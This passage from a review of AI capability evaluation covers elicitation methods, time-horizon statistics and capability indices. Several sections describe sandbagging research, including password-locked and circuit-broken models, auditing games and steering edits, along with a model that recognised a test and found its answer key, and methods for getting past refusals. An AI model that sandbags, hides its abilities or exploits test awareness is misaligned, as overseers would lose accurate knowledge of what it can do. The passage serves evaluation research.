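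McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when they told models after each submission whether it was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain depends on an outside judge to identify the correct answer, because the researchers credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks but stayed the same on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

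They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. With the shorter runs, average success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. The large gains probably overstate what a user without the answer key could obtain, because they came on the tests where such a user would find it hardest to pick out the right answer. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, warns against comparing a best-of-many score with a single-attempt score at a fixed budget, because the same model can produce both.

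### Removing refusals and training further

To get past a refusal, evaluators can rephrase the request, or the developer can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. METR wants evaluators to fix ethical refusals because a small amount of training would probably remove them. The main drawback of a helpful-only version is that outside evaluators depend on the developer for it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on, justify the choice, and describe any attempts to get around them.

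Fine-tuning, which is further training on the task, can bring out abilities that no known prompt has revealed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are worked answers from people or stronger models. If evaluators can grade answers but not write them, they can use reinforcement learning instead. Either way, they need computing power and permission to train the model, and good demonstrations can be expensive.

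A higher score after training can be hard to interpret, because the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same before training. The amount of training can help distinguish them, because a few examples can bring out a skill the model already has but can hardly teach it a whole subject. The distinction matters less for assessing risk if an attacker could do the same training, for instance on a stolen model.

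### METR's and AISI's procedures

The more prompts and settings evaluators try, the more likely they are to choose one that did well by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly with any of 20 prompts. On a set of 75 items, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 61% by chance. METR therefore has evaluators develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the model on another.

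NAAIMES, drawing on AISI's protocol, suggests splitting the data into three sets that share no items. Evaluators explore by hand on 2 to 5 items, tune their methods on 70–80% of the data, and keep 20–30% for the final score. For a benchmark of 100 items, this leaves about 25 for the final score, and if a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of 10 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and with a large benchmark evaluators can tune on a smaller share.

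In METR's procedure, evaluators run the model on the development tasks, read its failures and sort them into three categories. Spurious failures are unrelated to ability and easy to fix on any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, or an answer that the agent submits unchecked with plenty of budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are failures where a fix that helps on one task may do harm on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes.

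Evaluators fix all the spurious failures and try to reduce the rest. They can stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. Then they run the test tasks. If a spurious failure occurs there, they may fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success, but they still count real failures as failures.

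Counting a failed run as a success suits METR's aim, which is to estimate what moderate further elicitation could achieve without doing all of that work in advance. The weak point is that an evaluator who wants a low score could label spurious failures as real, so METR asks for a written account of every failure, which a third party can check against the transcripts. It also treats a total score that falls after runs are excluded or rerun as a sign of manipulation. METR describes the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the failure categories behave as it expects.

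AISI's checklist focuses more on experimental design. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They look for gross failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI varies the effort according to the attacker it has in mind, because attackers differ in skill and computing budget.

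### Experiments that hide an ability on purpose

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, evaluators can't tell whether the method was too weak or the model lacks the ability. Some researchers have therefore hidden an ability they knew a model had and checked which methods recover it.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The tasks were programming, mathematics, criticising faulty code and the multiple-choice MMLU exam. When answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when they had different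 passwords.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it but often stayed far below their hidden ability. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where a locked model that imitated a very weak one rarely found a correct solution for the training to reinforce.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, added models that were harder to unlock. The researchers made them by "circuit-breaking", which diverts a model's internal signals whenever the password is missing. They tested prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering (pushing the internal signals in a chosen direction) on models that included Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Prompting recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken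 models' programming ability. Steering failed, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, showed that a different form of steering works on multiple-choice questions. They change the model's internal state h, a long list of numbers, as follows:

h → h − (h·v)v + t·v

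Here v is a direction of length 1 that separates honest runs from underperforming ones, and t is the typical value along that direction in honest runs. The edit replaces the current value with t. One model had a value of −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked, and its accuracy jumped at around +31. Setting the value to zero, or adding a small amount to it, would leave the model below that threshold, which explains why cruder steering often fails.

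Le and colleagues measured recovery as the share of the gap between locked and honest accuracy that a method closes. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, their edit recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% for the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B, 94% for the base version and 44% for Gemma. It failed on circuit-broken models, which divert the signals again after each edit. The method also needs a few paired examples of the same model performing honestly and underperforming. The researchers could produce these with the password, but an evaluator who suspects a real model of underperforming may have no honest examples.

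The advice to rely on fine-tuning has become less secure too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on Mistral models. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the better of two fine-tuning variants in each case:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
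|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Adding random noise to the model | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| The paper's own method | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Five worked examples did much better than fine-tuning on the password-locked models, but much worse on the circuit-broken base model. The fine-tuning results varied a lot between trials, so training details probably matter. Evaluators don't know in advance what is limiting a model's performance, so they have good reason to try several methods and keep the best result.

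### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Password-locked models stand in for models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately underperform on a test. A model might do this to appear safer than it is, or because a dishonest developer trained it to. To sandbag on tests while working normally elsewhere, it has to recognise when someone is testing it.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a game to see whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other team had 160 person-hours to find them by reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring the models' internal signals. It correctly identified one sandbagger but recommended the other as the only model fit to deploy, and it wrongly suspected all three models that were not sandbagging. One of those three was a padded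 copy of the weak model that the team was using as its reference for honest performance. The rules rewarded very confident accusations, which probably made the team more suspicious.

In a second round the team could also train the models, and it got two of the five right. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, though the researchers established this for one of them only after the game, because the team had run out of time. The same training also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score is poor evidence of sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

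The demonstration had to come from the right test, because training on other tests did not work against a model that sandbagged selectively. Training against refusals recovered nothing, although Hofstätter and colleagues had found it effective on hidden programming ability. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Abilities may also be harder to draw out of models that choose to sandbag for their own reasons.

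Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a small model answer wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with one, even when the cue's wording was new to it. Their edit recovered 99% of the difference between the two scores.

Models can also recognise tests outside such experiments, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. Recognising a test is not in itself sandbagging, and on BrowseComp it led the model to the answer key, which would raise the score. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any remarks in which a model suspects a test and to discuss how the suspicion might have affected the result. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and researchers are still working out how to measure unspoken recognition.

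### From "we tried hard and it failed" to "it cannot"

A model that fails every try at a task may still be able to do it occasionally, even if the evaluators have found the best possible method. If it fails 50 independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone else with 50 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

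Other people may also find a better way to draw out a model's abilities. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests comparing the evaluators' skills and labour with those of the likely attackers. A hundred full-time testers can probably get more out of a model than a lone attacker, but they can't stand in for everyone who might work on an openly released model over several years. A developer that keeps control of the model can repeat the tests as methods improve, but it can't do so once others hold a copy.

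Some of a model's best methods may be ones people wouldn't think of. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did. Training them to imitate the experts could have made them worse. Reinforcement learning partly solves this by letting a model discover its own strategies, but there may be too many possibilities to search.

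Demonstrations also can't show a model how to do something that nobody else can do. Redwood Research replies that people can spend a week preparing an example of what a model does in five minutes. This should work for a while, but the argument becomes less convincing as models overtake the experts. In TheoPhysEval, for example, GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed errors in the specialists' solutions. Training may also miss abilities that emerge only in long use, such as learning from a month of experience, if developers can't train on anything that long.

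Redwood Research makes a more encouraging argument about sandbagging. A model that underperforms on only a few tasks will have an odd profile of abilities, which evaluators may notice. If it underperforms on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the underperformance. The argument is weaker for abilities that are hard to predict, because evaluators won't know that a low score is odd. Fine-tuning on other dangerous tasks doesn't rule out sandbagging either, since the model may be sandbagging only on the one in the test set. One of the two sandbagging models in the auditing game was selective in this way.

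A model could also resist reinforcement learning by never trying the strategies that would earn a high score. Evaluators can respond by proposing strategies themselves and checking that the model carries them out competently, but they need to know what competent work looks like. Redwood Research thought that the models of the time could barely reason their way to sandbagging, but after Opus 4.6's behaviour on BrowseComp, evaluators should no longer assume that models are this limited.

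The hidden-ability experiments are evidence for elicitation only to the extent that real cases resemble them. In a small-scale test, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Nobody can run such an experiment on an ability that no one has observed. Redwood Research still gives the experiments considerable weight, because it thinks "stop underperforming" should be simple for a model to learn, whatever caused the underperformance. Recovering abilities from several kinds of lock would support that view. The failures on circuit-broken models are a reason not to rely on any single method.

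METR asks evaluators to state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what further elicitation might add. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. If it fails, the original result is more convincing if the second team had a larger budget, permission to train the model, or good demonstrations that the first team lacked.

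## How can capability be estimated once models solve nearly every test item?

Better elicitation can't raise a score much if the model already solves nearly every item. To tell such models apart, evaluators can write longer tasks, combine results from many benchmarks on one scale, or read how the models reached their correct answers.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then gets six attempts at each task. METR checks the runs for cheating and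 fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so METR expects the agent to succeed half the time on tasks of length h. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β). If β is 0.6, this factor is about 0.55, and the success rate falls from 50% at the horizon to 35% on tasks twice as long and 23% on tasks four times as long.

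The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. With β at 0.6, tasks must be about five times shorter than h for the agent to succeed 80% of the time, and about 200 times shorter for 99%. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but only five-minute tasks with 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

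Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately (METR, 2026). If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent hasn't got worse at anything.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take people, not how long the agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might need much less time. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded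 every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why long horizons are imprecise

Suppose one model has a horizon of 16 hours and another has a horizon of 32. On tasks that take a person 8 hours, the formula with β = 0.6 predicts 65% success for the first and 77% for the second. The second model has twice the horizon, but its expected score is only 12 points higher. With 30 such tasks, the standard error of that gap is also about 12 points, so luck can hide the difference or reverse it. The test would need over 100 tasks for the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

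Running each task more often has limited value because an AI tends to get the same result each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data. A simplified version of METR's formula predicts that, if repeated runs were independent, an AI would get the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time. The actual share was 83%. A sixth attempt at a task that the AI has already failed five times adds little information, so evaluators need more tasks.

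Long tasks are expensive to make, largely because someone has to time people doing them. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Timing four people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of METR's suite, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others.

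The larger suite gave narrower intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on the old suite, with an interval from 110 to 1,268, and 320 minutes on the new one, with an interval from 170 to 729. But the estimates for some models changed a lot, though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time of the best horizon since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the estimated speed of progress depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

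METR's estimates also changed when it corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours, estimated in February 2026, to about 12 hours, the figure used in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

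METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February, because the best models could do almost all of its tasks. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. With β = 0.6, the two ends of the interval correspond to success rates of 51% and 84% on 8-hour tasks, a large difference in practice. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

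### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded with a new set of tasks, presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Many of the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

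On the new data, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. In the trend METR first published in March 2025, it doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold in a year. Progress has also outpaced an informed forecast described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That forecast, made before Opus 4.6 came out, put the best horizon at the end of 2026 at about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The comparison is loose because the forecast referred to the old suite.

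The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

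Results on the design task have improved, though. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would want to use.

The gap may be partly because reinforcement learning works best on answers a program can score. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show and people may disagree about it. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. The time-horizon formula requires a clear pass or fail for every attempt, and on the design task that verdict depends on who reads the designs and how strict they are. Two judgment tasks are also a small sample of researchers' work. Open-world evaluations, in which people read the transcripts of long, realistic tasks, are closer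 to real work but produce few data points for a trend line.

### What the reanalyses change

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then be as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, who work at the statistics department of the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They used the 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and replaced the logarithm with a smooth curve f that may bend but never falls:

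log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each AI has its own ability α, and all of them share β and f. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with the same β for every AI.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's data, a half-hour task is only slightly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two increases look the same size on METR's chart.

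In a second analysis, Nguyen and Fithian let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounted for AIs' tendency to succeed or fail on related tasks together. They tested both versions by fitting them to some groups of tasks and predicting results on the others. Both predicted more accurately than the straight-line formula on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, for which some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The recent models with horizons of many hours are less affected, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

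They also plotted the abilities α without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these almost matched METR's published horizons, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than it measures task length.

This matters for longer tasks because nobody knows whether f stays straight beyond about 30 hours, where the old data ended. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AIs, a small improvement could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty instead rises steeply with task length, even substantial improvements would barely change the horizon. A straight-line fit would not reveal either case, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

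The human task times are another source of error. METR treats each as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the times for all tasks were off in the same direction by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a little over four months of progress.

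The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts together and the doubling time stays the same. It would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that this could have happened if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data can't rule that out. Their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional, so the estimate would understate growth.

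*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a more serious criticism, arguing that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's formula assigns every two-hour task the same difficulty, although some are much harder than others. At a high success rate, the hard tasks pull the average down more than the easy ones can pull it up, because success can't exceed 100%. The analysis treats this as a shift in level that would change forecasts by no more than about a year, but a tenfold error matters much more to someone deciding which jobs to give a model today.

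Horizons also differ between sets of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, where Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. The doubling time is about five months, close to METR's. In some areas the method fails. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR on video understanding, where human time hardly predicted whether an AI would succeed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which computes horizons for mathematical programming puzzles, treats them as summaries of one benchmark, dependent on the people and tasks chosen. Likewise, "a working week" is best read as the level a model has reached on METR's software-related tasks, uncertain by a factor of two or more.

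### Combining benchmarks on one scale

Human time is a convenient measure of difficulty because everyone understands it, but evaluators can also work out difficulty from the AI results alone. Item response theory, which test designers use for school examinations, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same table of right and wrong answers. A common form is

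P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, and a the slope, or how sharply the item separates strong from weak. METR's formula has the same shape, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty by timing people. In ordinary item response theory, a computer starts with rough values, raises the difficulty of items that only strong models solve, raises the ability of models that solve difficult items, and continues until the values fit the data as well as possible.

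For example, suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 4, both with slope 1. Model A, with ability 4, and model B, with ability 5, score 98.2% and 99.3% on the easy benchmark, so they look about equal. On the hard one they score 50% and 73%. Suppose also that model C has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 88%, which puts its ability at 2. If enough other models have taken both tests to establish the two difficulties, an evaluator can compare C with B even if B has taken only the hard one.

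The method still needs some items that are hard for the model. The information an item gives about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model solves it. This product is 0.25 for an item the model solves half the time and 0.0099 for one it solves 99% of the time, so it takes about 25 of the easier items to give as much information as one of the harder ones. Combining several saturated benchmarks therefore adds very little information. The zero point of the ability scale is also arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of the unit is arbitrary too.

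The best-known scale of this type for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which treats each benchmark as a single item with one difficulty and one slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to about 40 benchmarks and about 200 models, using only published results. On the paper's scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On any one of the benchmarks alone, most models would have scored near 0% or 100%.

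But the index reduces everything a model can do to a single number, so a model that excels at mathematics but misreads images may get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, so training for those tests or more thorough elicitation can raise it too.

Results from ordinary work suggest that the highest index scores should be interpreted with caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

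Some forecasters use the index to estimate time horizons for models that METR hasn't measured, which combines the uncertainties of both methods. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks are very different, so the gap doesn't show that either measurement is wrong, but a reader who took the converted figure as the length of job a model can do in an office would greatly overestimate it.

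### Looking for a break in the trend

Evaluators can use a single continuous scale to test whether progress has sped up. The simplest test fits one line to the best scores before a certain date and another to those after it, then compares the slopes. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Doubling the old rate of 0.6 units a year adds only 0.15 units over three months, a quarter of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their simulated speed-up began abruptly on a single date, and a gradual one would be harder to detect.

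Anthropic has a practical reason to run this kind of test because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the definition. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect that capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's own contribution caused the change, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

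Anthropic keeps its own version of the capability index, called AECI, which METR used for an outside assessment. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's central estimate was that capabilities more broadly were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic's threshold is well above the low end of that range and far below the high end. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

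An index can show when the pace changed, but not why. METR thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of what led to METR's conclusion. The report adds that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

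Progress was already fast during the comparison period. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. METR's baseline starts in March of that year and probably includes much of this acceleration, so doubling the baseline rate is more impressive than doubling the long-run rate. The earlier acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

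Saying that progress has doubled also assumes that a unit means the same everywhere on the scale. The order of two models is fairly reliable, because a much stronger model will usually score higher on any reasonable test, but the distance between them is less certain. On METR's chart, an AI that crossed the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes seemed to improve greatly while its ability changed little, and a capability index could contain similar regions. An acceleration is more convincing if it appears on several scales that use different tasks.

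### Reading how models solve items they all get right

A score records only whether an answer was right. The transcript also contains the model's reasoning, tool calls and mistakes, and two models may solve the same item with very different skill. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether these differences can predict how models will do on harder items.

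In a truly saturated field, nobody could check such a prediction, because the harder items wouldn't exist. The researchers therefore simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each group of new models, the models from the half-year before served as references whose ability was known.
2. They called an item saturated if the three best reference models all solved it, and set the other items aside.
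3. They collected the new models' transcripts on the saturated items and removed every failed attempt, so that the number of right answers could give nothing away.
4. They predicted each new model's ability from these transcripts, then compared the prediction with its ability on the harder items, which they measured with item response theory.

The main test covered 16 models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Pairwise judging worked best. In this method, a language model judges which of two transcripts shows more ability, and the researchers use the reference models to convert these judgments into a position on the ability scale. The other methods scored transcripts one at a time, turned their text into lists of numbers (embeddings), or counted simple features such as length.

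As a baseline, the researchers gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower is better:

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Simple features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
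| Scoring one transcript | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging brought a typical prediction about 2.3 times closer to the truth. The squared error fell 5.3-fold, but squaring exaggerates the improvement. Its square root fell from 1.17 to 0.51.

The baseline is also easy to beat. New models are nearly always better than those of the previous half-year, so a forecaster who added the usual half-year's progress to the old average would probably have beaten the baseline without reading any transcripts. Some of the advantage of pairwise judging may reflect only that the new models are stronger. Its coding results are good enough that this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but an evaluator would need to compare it with a trend line. In science and mathematics, the improvement over the baseline was not statistically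 significant.

The researchers then removed parts of the transcripts to see where the useful information was. Removing the beginning, middle or end made little difference, which helps when a transcript is too long for the judge to read in full. Removing the model's reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Removing the tool calls and their results raised it by a similar amount in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding, even though they make up about half of the text in coding transcripts. Removing the model's messages to the user had no measurable effect.

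This is awkward for outside evaluators because companies with closed models usually hide the reasoning, so most of the models in the main test had openly available weights. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on coding transcripts from all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning hidden for every model. A developer can read its own models' full reasoning and should be able to do better, though it also has an interest in the result.

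The method has to work on models stronger than any the judge has been calibrated on, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In the main test, the error of pairwise judging did not grow as the new models got further ahead of the best reference model, while the error of every other method did. But when the researchers repeated the test for earlier half-years, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests in science and mathematics.

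The clearest failure came in early 2025, with the first group of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Using references from late 2024, the judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in the same period. Removing the unfamiliar reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the link between how a transcript looked and how able the model was had also changed.

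For safety, underestimating capability is more dangerous than overestimating it. The judges underestimated reasoning models just when this new kind of model had made an unusually large advance. An evaluator who has only saturated items would get no warning of such an error. Even a small set of problems that the previous models failed would have exposed it, because the reasoning models would have solved far more of them than the judges' estimates implied.

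## What do long real-world tasks and studies with people add?

Ordinary work takes days, depends on other people and rarely comes with an answer key, so it still contains many tasks that the best models fail. Evaluators can give an agent a real job and read closely what it did, or they can give a model to people and measure how much it helps them. Both methods are slow and produce small samples, and an agent working on the live internet can harm people who never agreed to take part.

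### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues call the first method open-world evaluation and describe it along five dimensions:

- **Openness:** does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms, or does it work in a sealed test environment?
- **Length and complexity:** would the task take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another?
- **Number of tasks:** are there few enough for someone to study each run in detail?
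- **Human intervention:** may people step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
- **Method:** do the evaluators rely mainly on reading transcripts, or on an average score?

Whether an evaluation counts as open-world depends more on the overall pattern of answers than on any one answer. An experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game counts, even though it ran in a closed environment, because it was a single long task that people judged by watching. GDPval, OpenAI's set of long professional tasks, could be classed as an open-world evaluation or an ordinary benchmark, depending on the grader. It resembles an open-world evaluation when human experts grade it, but the most commonly quoted results come from a version that uses an AI grader and works like an ordinary benchmark.

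Open-world evaluations are mainly useful when benchmarks understate what a model can do. A few runs may be enough to find the most an agent can do, if the evaluators give it a large budget and help it past incidental obstacles, but estimating its average performance takes many runs.

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test programming, so the researchers were more interested in the other steps, such as setting up security certificates, publishing a privacy policy and dealing with Apple's review.

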